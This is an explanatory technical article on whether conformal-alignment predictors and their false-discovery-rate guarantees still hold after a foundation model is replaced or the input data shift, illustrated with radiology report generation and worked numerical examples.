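# Do alignment predictors trained on limited labelled data transfer to new foundation models and new data?

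## What an alignment predictor is and what can shift

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks, such as answering questions or describing images. Some of its outputs are wrong, and the wrong ones often look as fluent as the rest. An alignment predictor is a second model, usually far smaller, that estimates whether an output meets a stated standard. Its builders train it on outputs that someone has already checked. If the estimates are reliable, people can use the high-scoring outputs directly and send the others to an expert.

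The checked outputs date from a particular time, but developers update and replace foundation models, and users start asking different things. Checking a new batch costs money, so it matters whether a predictor built on the old batch still works. Below, f stands for the foundation model and g for the predictor.

"Alignment" here means that an output has some desired property, which may vary with the context (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024, *Conformal Alignment*). An answer can be aligned because it is correct, harmless, or in agreement with what an expert would write. This is more modest than the usual meaning in AI safety, which is that a system pursues the goals its developers intend.

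### Reading chest X-rays

For example, radiologists are in short supply, so a hospital might want a model to draft its reports. Gui and colleagues gave this shortage as their motivation in their conference slides. In their experiment, f was an image network joined to the language model GPT-2, which the team fine-tuned on 43,300 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. For each further scan, f generated a report. CheXbert, an automatic labeller, reduced this report and the radiologist's to 14 yes-or-no entries each. The team counted the generated report as aligned if at least 12 entries matched.

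X is the scan, f(X) the generated report and E the radiologist's report. An alignment function compares the two reports and returns a score A, and the generated report is aligned if A exceeds a cut-off c. New scans have no E, so A can't be computed for them, and the alignment predictor g estimates it instead. The team randomly split the reference data, the scans that do have an E, into two parts. They trained g on one part and used the other, the calibration data, to decide how high g's estimate must be for a report to be trusted. This procedure, Conformal Alignment, chooses that threshold to limit the average share of unaligned reports among the trusted ones. About 500 reference scans were enough for useful selection.

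Five hundred labels are easy to collect when CheXbert does the comparison, but much harder to collect from experts. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists graded 970 generated reports against the images. A score built on CheXbert's labels showed no positive association with the radiologists' verdicts (the rank correlation across studies was −0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero). The radiologists also rejected 30 of the 97 original, human-written reports. A predictor that forecasts CheXbert matches very well may therefore be of little use for predicting whether a doctor would accept the report.

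Labels are scarce because they take experts' time. The radiologists in that study finished 97 of 293 eligible cases in the hours allotted. ReXVal, a standard collection for testing report-quality scores, has labels from six radiologists on 50 scans with four candidate reports each, according to *ReEvalMed* (2025). RadCliQ, one such score, has weights fitted to radiologists' error counts on 160 annotated pairs, according to *CLEAR* (2025). More annotators would not settle every label, because experts disagree. In the 300 body-CT reports behind *RadMatch* (2026), radiologists disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which errors existed.

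Current language models are often overconfident, so there is interest in a separate g, even though prompting f for its confidence would take less work. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) starts from the same problem and presents a method for training medical models to state their confidence more accurately.

### Four kinds of predictor

Predictors differ most in what they take as input, and the input decides what a new f disturbs.

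Classifiers on uncertainty features use repeated answers to the same input. Gui and colleagues had f write ten reports for each scan, measured how similar they were and how many distinct meanings they contained, and fed these numbers to a simple statistical model such as logistic regression. This assumes that reports which contradict each other are probably unreliable. If a newer f words all its reports on a scan similarly, agreement will be high even when the reports are wrong, and the rule g learned from the older f will give misleading predictions.

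A probe is a small classifier whose input is f's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. These numbers have no shared meaning across networks, and their count often differs too. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) studied three types of image network, which represent an X-ray with 1,024, 384 and 320 numbers. A probe built for one of them cannot run on another without some form of translation. A fine-tuned version of the same network keeps the format, though the values may change.

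Judges and reward models take the prompt and the answer as text. A judge is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to evaluate other models' answers. A reward model returns a single score, and developers typically fit it to people's preferences between answers. Neither needs access to f's internals, so a change of model affects them only through the text of the answers, which may have an unfamiliar style or new kinds of mistakes.

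A correctness model estimates the probability that another model's answer is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) defines the term broadly enough to include probes and self-rating prompts. In the narrower sense, a correctness model is a language model fine-tuned on answers labelled right or wrong. The paper's version takes the question, the answer and the name of the model that answered. It was trained on roughly 10,000 graded answers per model, far more than the few hundred labels in the X-ray case. When f is new, the training data contains no graded answers under its name.

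### Data shift and model change

Suppose a hospital has a working g and then faces either a data shift or a model change. In a data shift, the prompts change but f stays the same, as when a second hospital with older patients and different scanners adopts the software. In a model change, the prompts stay the same but the vendor replaces f, fine-tunes it, or changes a setting such as how randomly it samples words. If the hospital keeps using its old labels after either change, it has stale calibration, meaning calibration data from an earlier model, configuration or mix of prompts.

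Transfer requires some assumption about how the old and new situations relate. *Causality matters in medical imaging* argues that without any assumptions about the differences, performance on the new data can be arbitrarily poor, which arguably makes learning from the training set pointless. The most common assumption is covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the chance of alignment given a particular input does not. For instance, the second hospital may see more patients with enlarged hearts, while f remains just as likely to describe any given scan correctly.

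Under concept shift, that chance itself changes, and a difference in reporting habits is enough to cause this. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote radiologists' reference reports in other styles. Radiologists agreed that the clinical interpretation was unchanged in 98.8% of the pairs checked, but the automatic scores still changed. On one metric, just condensing the normal findings in the references moved the third-placed model to first and the first-placed model to second. So if the second hospital's radiologists write tersely and a generated report must match theirs to pass, the same report for the same scan can pass at one hospital and fail at the other.

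Some evidence suggests that such differences in labelling matter more in radiology than differences between the images. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on four large public collections and tested each one on data from elsewhere. Predictions of enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs transferred well, but predictions of pneumonia and "infiltration", a loosely used term, did not. The team argued that a change in the images alone would not produce this pattern, and that institutions attach different meanings to the same label. This inference is indirect, and they present it as a reason for further work. It is consistent, though, with the results when others relabelled some of the images and found very poor agreement with the original positive labels for pneumonia.

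Definitions of covariate shift vary. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes using the term for any change in the inputs, whether or not their relation to the outcome stays fixed. The stricter definition, which requires a fixed relation, is more useful here because it separates the manageable case from the hard one, in which the relation also changes.

The kind of shift a new f causes depends on g's input. If the input is the scan alone, a new f generally causes concept shift, because the same scan now yields a different report with a different chance of being right. A judge is better placed in principle, because its input includes the report. Whether a given report on a given scan is right doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so a new f changes only which reports the judge receives. However, a judge with limited training may not have learned to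 assess reports unlike its training examples. Probes are the worst placed, since the same activation values may represent something different in the new network.

### Ranking, probability and guarantee

"Does g still work?" can mean several things, and the answers can differ.

Transfer can mean that the predictor g still ranks aligned outputs above misaligned ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve, also AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen aligned output scores higher than a randomly chosen misaligned one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

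g can also be judged on whether its probabilities are accurate, so that about 80% of the reports it scores at 0.8 are aligned. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this. It is computed by grouping the outputs by score, taking the gap between the average score and the observed frequency of aligned reports in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

The last is whether a statistical guarantee built on g still holds. Two quantities describe a rule that selects outputs to trust:

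- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of misaligned outputs among those selected. If R is the number selected and V the number of these that are misaligned, FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)], where E here denotes the average over repeated samples of data.
- Power is the expected share of all truly aligned outputs that the rule selects.

A guarantee such as "FDR at most 10%" usually depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new ones would not change their joint probability. Scans drawn at random from the same pool and passed through the same f are exchangeable, but last year's scans from another hospital are generally not exchangeable with the new ones.

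Some methods return a set of candidate answers instead of judging a single one. They guarantee coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer or, for free text, at least one acceptable answer. Kontogeorgis and colleagues built such sets from ten generated reports per scan, aiming for 70% coverage. They calibrated with CheXbert's labels, so the guarantee applied only to CheXbert's criterion, and then checked coverage against the radiologists' grades. One method reached 67 to 68% with about five reports per set. Another reached 75 to 76%, but only by returning nearly all ten, which is of little use to a doctor who needs one report. These figures come from a single split of the data, so the first method's small shortfall means little by itself.

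An invented example shows how ranking, probability and guarantee can fail separately. Suppose g scores every report either 0.8 or 0.2, and the hospital trusts those scored 0.8. The hospital checks 200 reports from the old f and 200 from a new f that makes more mistakes.

| | Old f | New f |
|---|---|---|
| Reports at 0.8 | 100, of which 80 aligned | 64, of which 32 aligned |
| Reports at 0.2 | 100, of which 20 aligned | 136, of which 8 aligned |
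| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 |
| Misaligned share of trusted reports | 20% | 50% |
| Share of aligned reports that the hospital trusts | 80% | 80% |

With either f, 80% of the aligned reports and 20% of the misaligned ones score 0.8. An aligned report therefore beats a misaligned one in 64% of random pairs and ties in 32%, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 both times. Only the share of aligned reports has changed, from 100 in 200 to 40 in 200, and AUC does not depend on how common the predicted event is, as *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* also points out. But among reports that score 0.8, the misaligned share has risen from one in five to one in two, and a hospital that accepts those reports could not tell this from the AUC.

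Real predictors can also become miscalibrated while their AUC stays high. Badea and colleagues added the same constant to all of an X-ray classifier's raw scores for a given finding. The AUC did not change, while the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, moved by up to 0.00135, a tiny effect from an artificial intervention. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a more serious error in a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist treatment. On outside patients, the model's AUC was close to 0.90, but only about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted. *Validation is not enough*, which followed several clinical systems after deployment, found that calibration worsened first, while AUC stayed acceptable for extended periods. All of these systems predict facts about patients rather than the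 quality of another model's output, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often it affects alignment predictors.

The guarantee can also hold when the ranking is poor. Conformal Alignment permits any g. If g's scores were random noise and bad reports were common, the procedure would still keep the FDR at its target under exchangeability, but it would lose power because it would mostly select nothing. The number of trusted reports depends on both how many good reports f writes and how well g separates them from bad ones. So if this number falls after an update, a hospital cannot tell from the count alone which model caused the drop.

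## The guarantee for a fixed model, and what replacing the model does to it

Conformal Alignment's guarantee holds however badly the predictor g ranks the outputs, but only if the foundation model f stays the same. Gui and colleagues treat the model as "given and fixed". A hospital that uses the method therefore needs to know which steps to repeat after a model update and what can go wrong if it skips them.

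### From scores to a set of trusted outputs

The method adapts conformal selection, which Jin and Candès (2022) developed in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* for tasks such as shortlisting drug candidates. They developed it because coverage, the more familiar guarantee, does not protect people who act on only some of the predictions. In a collection of molecules of which about 3% were active against HIV, they built prediction sets with 90% coverage and shortlisted every molecule whose set contained only the label "active". About 80% of the shortlisted molecules were inactive. Coverage still held overall because most of the sets contained both labels and so could not be wrong. The errors were in the few sets that contained only one label, and the shortlist was drawn from those sets.

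Conformal selection limits the errors among the selected cases directly. For X-ray reports, the hospital starts with its reference data and a batch of m new scans. It fixes the alignment cut-off c and the highest FDR it will tolerate, α, in advance. Choosing c after looking at the calibration data could invalidate the guarantee. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run f on every reference scan and compute the alignment score A by comparing f(X) with E.
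2. Split the reference data at random into a training part and a calibration part with n units.
3. Fit g on the training part and then freeze it.
4. Use g to score f's outputs on the calibration scans and on the new scans.
5. For each new output, count the misaligned calibration outputs that score at least as high. If there are b of them, the output's conformal p-value is p = (1 + b) / (n + 1).
6. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m. Select the k outputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

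A small p-value means few known mistakes scored as high as this output. The last step is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard rule for testing many hypotheses at once. Its limit, αk/m, rises with k because a longer list can contain more mistakes without raising the proportion of mistakes.

For example, take 99 calibration units, five new outputs and α = 0.1:

| New output, by score | Misaligned calibration units scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit |
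|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3rd | 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4th | 12 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 5th | 25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The third output is the last one within its limit, so the procedure selects the top three.

Gui and colleagues also give an equivalent rule that is easier to interpret. For any score t, (1 + b) / (n + 1) estimates how often an output is misaligned and scores at least t. Multiplying this by m gives the expected number of such outputs in the new batch, and dividing by the number of new outputs that score at least t gives the estimated share of those that are misaligned. The procedure uses the lowest t at which this share is at most α. In the example, the estimated share is 5 × 0.05 / 3, or about 8%, for the top three outputs and about 16% for the top four. When f changes, it matters that the number of misaligned outputs is estimated from the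 calibration data, while the number scoring at least t is counted in the new batch.

The paper's main theorem guarantees that the FDR is at most α if each new unit is exchangeable with the calibration units, given the other new units. The theorem also requires g's scores to be bounded and have no ties, but adding a little random noise can break ties. It holds for calibration sets of any size and does not require f or g to be accurate.

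The FDR is an average over batches, so the share of errors in a single batch can be much higher. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) reports a test of conformal selection on molecules in which, with well-matched calibration data, the measured FDR was 0.139 against a target of 0.1, a difference within sampling error. But 67% of the repetitions selected nothing. If their error share was counted as zero, as the definition of FDR requires, the repetitions that did select something averaged about 42% errors. A hospital with one batch of trusted reports may care more about the share of errors in that batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on this share that hold for all cut-offs simultaneously, though they also require exchangeability.

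### Why g can be inaccurate

The proof relies on ranking the n calibration units and one new unit together. Misaligned units come first, from the highest score to the lowest, followed by the aligned units. If the new unit is misaligned and b units rank ahead of it, its position is 1 + b and its p-value is (1 + b)/(n + 1). Under exchangeability, the new unit is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions. The probability that it is misaligned and has a p-value of at most t is therefore at most t.

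g determines the order of the line, but all positions are equally likely whether g is excellent or random. A poor g only costs power, because high-scoring mistakes in the calibration data make the p-values large.

The FDR for the whole batch is the sum of what each output adds to it on average. When the procedure selects k outputs, each misaligned one among them adds 1/k. A misaligned output can be selected only if its p-value is at most αk/m, which for a fixed k has probability at most αk/m. Each output therefore adds at most α/m on average, and all m outputs together add at most α. This sketch treats k as fixed, although k depends on the p-values. Jin and Candès address this by using exchangeability again to show that, once the set of scores is known, the new unit's position in the line is independent of what determines k.

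This argument depends only on the order of g's scores. Halving every score would make g poorly calibrated but leave every p-value unchanged, so the guarantee can hold even for a predictor with a very high ECE.

The error rate of f does affect the p-values. The argument limits the probability that an output both is misaligned and has a small p-value. Among misaligned outputs alone, small p-values are more common. If 20% of f's outputs are misaligned, they occupy the first fifth of the line, and about a quarter of them have p-values of 0.05 or less. If a new f makes mistakes more often, the old p-values will be too small even if g ranks as well as before.

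### The original experiments

Besides the X-ray reports, Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 questions from CoQA, each about a supplied passage. The foundation models were OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which each have 13 billion parameters. Both are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful for understanding how the method behaves.

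An answer counted as aligned if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of the word sequence it shares with the reference answer, was at least 0.3. This standard is crude. For example, LLaMA-2 answered "Kit Kat Klub" when asked which club Sally Bowles works at in the film *Cabaret*, but the reference was "KitKat", so the answer counted as misaligned. Its score from g was 0.505, above the threshold of 0.388 in that example, so it counted as a false discovery even though most people would accept the answer.

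g was the same kind of classifier as in the X-ray experiment. It used 20 answers per question, and its inputs also included f's own estimate that its answer was true. The team tried reference sets of 100, 500 and 2,000 questions. In the main setup, 20% of these went to tuning the inputs, 50% to fitting g and the remaining 30% to calibration, so a set of 500 left 150 calibration units. Each run selected from 500 new questions, and the team averaged over 500 runs.

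The FDR stayed near or below its target. At α = 0.05, power was near zero for OPT-13B and reached 0.50 for LLaMA-2-13B-chat. The stronger model gave the method more aligned answers to select, since less than a quarter of LLaMA-2's answers were misaligned, compared with about half of OPT-13B's. Larger reference sets raised power slightly and made results more stable. Power was lower on X-ray reports than on questions, which the team attributed to a harder task and a model fine-tuned on limited data.

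They also tried trusting any answer that f itself gave a probability of at least 1 − α of being true, which needs no calibration data. This shortcut exceeded the target FDR and found fewer of the aligned answers. Simple word overlap between repeated answers was one of g's most useful inputs.

These results show that a few hundred labels can be enough under matched conditions, but they are not evidence about transfer, because the team fitted a separate g for each model and calibrated it on that model's own answers. A transfer test would have used the g or the calibration data from OPT-13B to select among LLaMA-2's answers.

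### What an update breaks

Suppose the five outputs in the example came from an updated f, but the hospital calibrated on the old one. Had it run the updated f on the same 99 calibration scans, the counts would have been 0, 3, 9, 24 and 50, giving p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.51. The second p-value just meets its limit of 0.04 and the third exceeds its limit of 0.06, so the procedure would select two outputs. Calibrating on the old f selects three, and the estimated share of mistakes among them is about 17%, twice the estimate from the old calibration data.

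The scans and the radiologists' reports were the same in both calculations. The theorem requires the pairs (X, E) to be exchangeable, and replacing f does not affect them. With a fixed f, the same functions are applied to every pair, so the alignment scores and predictions are exchangeable too. After an update, the calibration outputs come from the old f and the new outputs come from the new f. A new unit is then no longer equally likely to take each position in the ranking, even though the pairs are still exchangeable.

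Bai and Jin (2026) extend the method in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* and make the condition more explicit by requiring the triplets of score, model output and true label to be exchangeable. Replacing f changes the output in the new triplets but not in the old ones. Their method also handles graded harms, such as the number of key findings on which two reports differ, so a report with one small error can count for less than a report with five. As before, validity does not depend on the choice of score.

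*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) extends the method to outputs that arrive one at a time, which Gui and colleagues had listed as future work in their slides. This version decides on each output immediately and adds later feedback to the calibration data. It still takes a single pre-trained f. If the vendor replaced f partway through, the calibration data would mix the two models' mistakes.

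### Old or fresh g, old or fresh calibration data

After an update, the hospital can keep or replace g, and it can separately keep or replace the calibration data.

| | Old calibration data | Fresh calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| **Old g** | No guarantee | FDR at most α, but power may fall |
| **Fresh g** | No guarantee | FDR at most α, with power depending on the fresh g |

The guarantee holds for an old g with fresh calibration data because the theorem allows any g fixed before calibration, including one trained on another model's outputs. If the old g ranks the new reports badly, the procedure will select fewer of them, but the guarantee will still hold. This option works only if g can still run on the new f, and a probe may not be able to.

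A fresh g with old calibration data may look like the better compromise, since g is the part that learned about f. But the count b then comes from the old model's mistakes, and nothing in the procedure measures how often the new model's mistakes score highly. The FDR may still turn out to be below α, especially if g separates good and bad reports well, but the theorem no longer ensures it. So if the hospital can afford only a small number of new labels, it should generally spend them on calibration first. (How many it needs is a separate question, taken up under recalibration.)

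With enough labels it can replace both, provided it trains and calibrates on separate examples. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which concerns language-model classifiers that trigger actions, recommends a fixed order after any update to the scorer: train, validate, freeze, calibrate on separate data, then deploy. The same order makes sense for a new f, which must also be frozen before calibration starts.

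Collecting calibration data for a new model f may not require more expert time. The radiologist's report E does not depend on f, so the hospital can run the new f on its old scans and use CheXbert to compare the results with the reports it already has. This does not work if experts graded f's reports directly, as the radiologists in Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study did. Those grades apply only to the old model's reports, so someone has to grade the new model's reports from scratch. CheXbert's labels are easier to refresh, but they did not track the radiologists' verdicts.

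Reusing old scans also risks violating Gui and colleagues' requirement that the reference scans be independent of f's training. If the vendor trained the new f on the hospital's calibration scans, or on a public collection that includes them, f will probably perform better on those scans than on new patients. The hospital will then see too few high-scoring mistakes, which will make its p-values too small.

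The molecule experiment shows how large this kind of error can be. In one condition, the calibration molecules shared scaffolds (core structures) with the molecules used to train the model, while the test molecules had new ones. The model was more accurate on the familiar scaffolds. At targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the measured FDR was 0.298, 0.303 and 0.358, compared with 0.139, 0.165 and 0.302 when the calibration molecules also had new scaffolds. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant only at the 0.2 target, but the FDR with mismatched calibration was clearly above target at all three. The mismatch here came from the data, with the model held fixed, but a new f trained on the calibration scans would create the same mismatch.

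### When stale calibration is harmless

Gui and colleagues do not consider a changed f, but a short extension of their large-sample analysis shows when the FDR can still be acceptable without a guarantee. The extension assumes that the outputs are independent, the calibration set and the new batch are both large, and the selection cut-off converges to one value with a non-negligible share of outputs above it.

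Let H(t) be the probability that an output is misaligned and that g scores it at least t. Let H_old(t) be this probability for the model that produced the calibration data, and H_new(t) the probability for the model now in use. With many calibration units, (1 + b) / (n + 1) approaches H_old(t), so a new output with score t has a stale p-value of about H_old(t). Let S(t) be the share of new outputs that score at least t, which the hospital can observe directly.

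The procedure picks a cut-off t at which H_old(t) / S(t) is at most α. The actual share of misaligned outputs among those selected is H_new(t) / S(t). Therefore

FDR ≈ H_new(t) / S(t) = [H_new(t) / H_old(t)] × [H_old(t) / S(t)] ≤ [H_new(t) / H_old(t)] × α.

If H does not rise at any t, the stale p-values remain valid and the FDR stays at or below α. If H rises by at most a factor κ at every t, the FDR is at most κα. Only the ratio at the chosen cut-off affects the result, but the hospital doesn't know in advance where the cut-off will fall, so the guarantee has to cover every t.

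In the example with five outputs, the fresh p-values were at most twice the stale ones, which corresponds to a κ of about 2. The earlier invented example, in which g scored every report either 0.8 or 0.2, gives a κ of 1.6. The share of misaligned reports rose from 50% to 80%, while the distribution of misaligned reports' scores stayed the same. H therefore rose by a factor of 80/50 throughout, and a hospital aiming for an FDR of 10% could get 16%.

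When f improves, H falls at the lowest scores, where it equals the overall error rate, but it can rise at the high scores that determine which reports the hospital trusts. Suppose the old f misaligns 300 of 1,000 reports, and g gives 500 of the 1,000 a score above 0.8, including 25 misaligned ones. The new f misaligns only 150 reports, and g again scores 500 above 0.8, but 50 of these are misaligned because the remaining mistakes are fluent and consistent. If the target FDR is 5%, calibration on the old model's reports puts the cut-off at 0.8, where the new model's actual FDR is 10%.

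There is some reason to worry about this pattern. Gui and colleagues observed that LLaMA-2, the stronger of their two models, also seemed more overconfident when judging its own answers. That is one comparison between two old models, and it concerns only one of g's inputs. But improvements in f may well first remove the obvious mistakes, which g was already scoring low.

Conversely, if a worse f adds only mistakes that g scores far below the cut-off, H rises at low scores but the trusted reports are unaffected.

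A variant of the procedure protects against a change in how often f makes mistakes. Jin and Candès describe p-values that divide 1 + b by the number of misaligned calibration units plus one, instead of by n + 1. These p-values depend only on how f's mistakes score, not on how often f makes them. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses the same idea to decide which machine-generated labels to keep. In the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the mistakes of both models score alike, so the variant would keep the FDR below α after the update. The variant has lower power because its p-values are larger. It would not help with the model whose remaining mistakes are fluent, because the scores of the mistakes have changed.

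Weighted p-values can correct for some known changes in the mix of prompts, but replacing f usually changes the chance of alignment for the same prompt. The condition on H covers both kinds of change, but it is hard to use as a check. Estimating H_new requires labelled outputs from the new f, and a hospital with enough of those can recalibrate with them directly.

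## Theory: which guarantees survive a shift in the data

A hospital can sometimes rely on a guarantee calibrated on another hospital's data, but only if it knows how their data differ. The most favourable case is covariate shift, in which only the mix of scans differs. The other hospital's labels are still correct, so the hospital can reuse them, weighted to match its own mix of scans.

### Reweighting old labels

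*Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) extends conformal selection in this way. Each calibration scan x gets a weight w(x), its probability at the second hospital divided by its probability at the first. Suppose 10% of the first hospital's scans and 55% of the second's show an enlarged heart, and the scans are otherwise alike. A scan with an enlarged heart then has weight 55/10 = 5.5, and any other scan has weight 45/90 = 0.5.

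The ordinary p-value, (1 + b) / (n + 1), counts misaligned calibration outputs. The weighted p-value adds up their weights instead:

p = (w_new + B) / (w_new + W)

Here w_new is the new scan's weight, B is the total weight of the misaligned calibration outputs that score at least as high as the new output, and W is the total weight of all calibration outputs. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary p-value.

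For example, suppose 10 of 100 calibration scans show an enlarged heart, so W = 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 5.5 = 100. A new report describes an enlarged heart, and two misaligned calibration reports score at least as high, one from each group. The ordinary p-value is 3/101, or about 0.03. The weighted p-value is (5.5 + 0.5 + 5.5) / 105.5, or about 0.11, because it gives much more weight to mistakes on enlarged hearts.

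This formula holds only if the same weight w(x) converts the old probability into the new one for both "scan x with an aligned report" and "scan x with a misaligned report". The first hospital must also have had some chance of seeing every kind of scan that the second one sees. If it never scanned children, it has no labels to reweight for them.

Under this condition, each weighted p-value is valid on its own, just as an ordinary one is under exchangeability. Selecting from a batch is harder. Ordinary p-values tend to rise and fall together because they share the same calibration data. If the calibration mistakes score low, every new output gets a smaller p-value. This positive dependence is enough for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the FDR, but weights can break it. One output may get a small p-value only because the calibration mistakes scoring above it have small weights,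 and other outputs may then have larger p-values. Jin and Candès constructed a case where positive dependence fails, so the usual proof does not apply to weighted p-values.

Their own procedure, weighted conformalized selection, gives each output its own limit. For output j in a batch of m, it works as follows:

1. Treat j as one more misaligned calibration output, with its own weight, and recompute the p-values of all the other new outputs.
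2. Set j's p-value to zero, apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the batch, and record the number of outputs selected, R_j.
3. Shortlist j if its actual weighted p-value is at most αR_j/m.

R_j can differ between outputs, so a final step removes outputs from the shortlist until every remaining R_j is no larger than the number of outputs left. Two other versions first multiply R_j by a random number between 0 and 1, so they remove fewer outputs.

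This restores the argument from the previous section, in which each output adds at most α/m to the FDR. A misaligned output j on the final list adds at most 1/R_j, since the list has at least R_j entries. The chance that its p-value falls within the limit is at most αR_j/m, because R_j does not depend on how j ranks against the calibration data. Multiplying these two bounds gives α/m, so with exact weights and independent examples, the FDR is at most α at any sample size.

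In practice, Benjamini-Hochberg with weighted p-values may do just as well as weighted conformalized selection, and it is simpler. The team tested both on 41,127 molecules screened for activity against HIV, with a calibration set chosen to favour molecules with high predicted activity. Both kept the FDR at or below targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, apart from random fluctuation. But the team knew the weights exactly, because it had set the selection probabilities itself. In theory, the simpler method also controls the FDR in the limit of large calibration sets if the weights are bounded.

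A hospital would have to estimate the weights. It can do this without labels, for instance by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' scans apart, but errors in the weights loosen the guarantee. Let γ be the largest factor by which any estimated weight is too high or too low. For a large batch, Jin and Candès bound the FDR by roughly γ²α. With a target of α = 10%, the bound is 14.4% if γ = 1.2 and 40% if γ = 2. Like the κα bound for stale calibration, this is a multiple of the target. Because γ is the largest error, a single rare kind of scan can determine the bound. If the two hospitals' scans are in fact alike, the guarantee would hold without weights, and badly estimated weights can break it.

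Estimating a weight for a whole image is hard, so the hospital would probably use a summary such as heart size. The assumption is then that, among scans with the same heart size, g's scores and the chance of alignment follow the same pattern at both hospitals. An older population with more varied illnesses could easily violate this.

### The cost in sample size

Even perfect weights make the old labels less informative, because a few of them do most of the work. A common measure is the effective sample size:

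(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example, 90 calibration scans have weight 0.5 and 10 have weight 5.5. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 90 × 0.25 + 10 × 30.25 = 325, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / 325, or about 31. The 10 scans with enlarged hearts have 55% of the total weight, so a chance mistake in one of them has a large effect on the p-values.

The effective size grows in proportion to the number of labels as long as the mix stays the same. The second hospital would need about 325 of the old labels to match 100 unweighted ones, and the 150 calibration units in Gui and colleagues' setup would have an effective size of about 46. By this measure, 31 fresh labels from the second hospital would be as useful as the 100 old ones, and using them would not require assuming covariate shift or estimating weights.

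Weighting reduces power in another way, by raising the smallest possible p-value. Even if no misaligned calibration report scores as high as a new report on an enlarged heart, the new report's p-value is 5.5 / 105.5, or about 0.05. At a target of 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg can select that report only if it selects more than half the batch. Without weights, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and selecting a tenth of the batch would be enough.

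### Why weighting by prompt cannot repair a model change

Suppose the vendor replaces f while the hospital's scans stay the same. Every scan is as common as before, so every weight is 1 and the weighted p-values equal the stale ones. Weighting therefore doesn't correct for the change in f, even though the new f may be right more or less often on the same scans.

No other choice of w(x) would help, because w(x) depends only on the scan. Suppose the old f described a certain kind of scan correctly 90% of the time and the new f does so 70% of the time. To match the new data, the hospital would have to multiply the aligned cases by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and the misaligned cases by 0.3/0.1 = 3, but w(x) is the same for both. The hospital could weight the two outcomes differently, but it would need labels from the new f to know the 70% figure.

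There is an exception if g uses features of the output, such as the number of distinct meanings in ten generated reports. Suppose that reports with the same feature values are equally likely to be aligned whichever model wrote them. The change of model is then a covariate shift in the features. The hospital can run the new f on unlabelled scans, measure how often each feature value now occurs, and weight the old calibration outputs accordingly. The proof for weighted p-values still applies, with the features in place of the scan.

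The earlier invented example shows what happens when this assumption is wrong. With the old f, 100 of 200 reports scored 0.8, and 80 of those were aligned. With the new f, 64 of 200 scored 0.8. If the score is the feature, the weights are 64/100 = 0.64 for reports at 0.8 and 136/100 = 1.36 for those at 0.2. Weighting changes how many trusted reports the hospital expects, but the estimated share of mistakes among them stays at 20%, while the actual share was 50%. Without labels from the new f, the hospital knows only how many reports got each score. Those counts are equally compatible with 20% and 50%, so it can't check the assumption behind the weights.

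More detailed features make the assumption more plausible but the weights less usable. When the features are the scan and the full text of the report, as they are for a judge, the assumption holds. But the old f may have had almost no chance of writing that exact report, in which case the calibration data contain nothing to reweight. With a coarse feature such as a single score, the two models' distributions overlap well, but the same score may correspond to a different probability of alignment for each model. For a probe, which reads activations, even the overlap is doubtful.

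### Bounds for small shifts of unknown form

If the hospital can't describe the shift but believes it is small, it can bound how much the shift weakens the guarantee, using the total variation distance between the old and new data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

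If the calibration data all come from one distribution and the new data from another, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof. Once calibration has fixed the threshold, "the true answer's score is within the threshold" is a single event, so its probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance. This holds for every calibration set, so it also holds on average over calibration sets.

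Suppose the share of enlarged hearts rises from 10% to 15% and nothing else changes. The total variation distance is 0.05, so prediction sets with a 90% guarantee still have at least 85% coverage. If the share rises to 55%, the distance is 0.45 and the guaranteed coverage falls to 45%. Weighting would be more useful in that case, since the hospital knows what changed.

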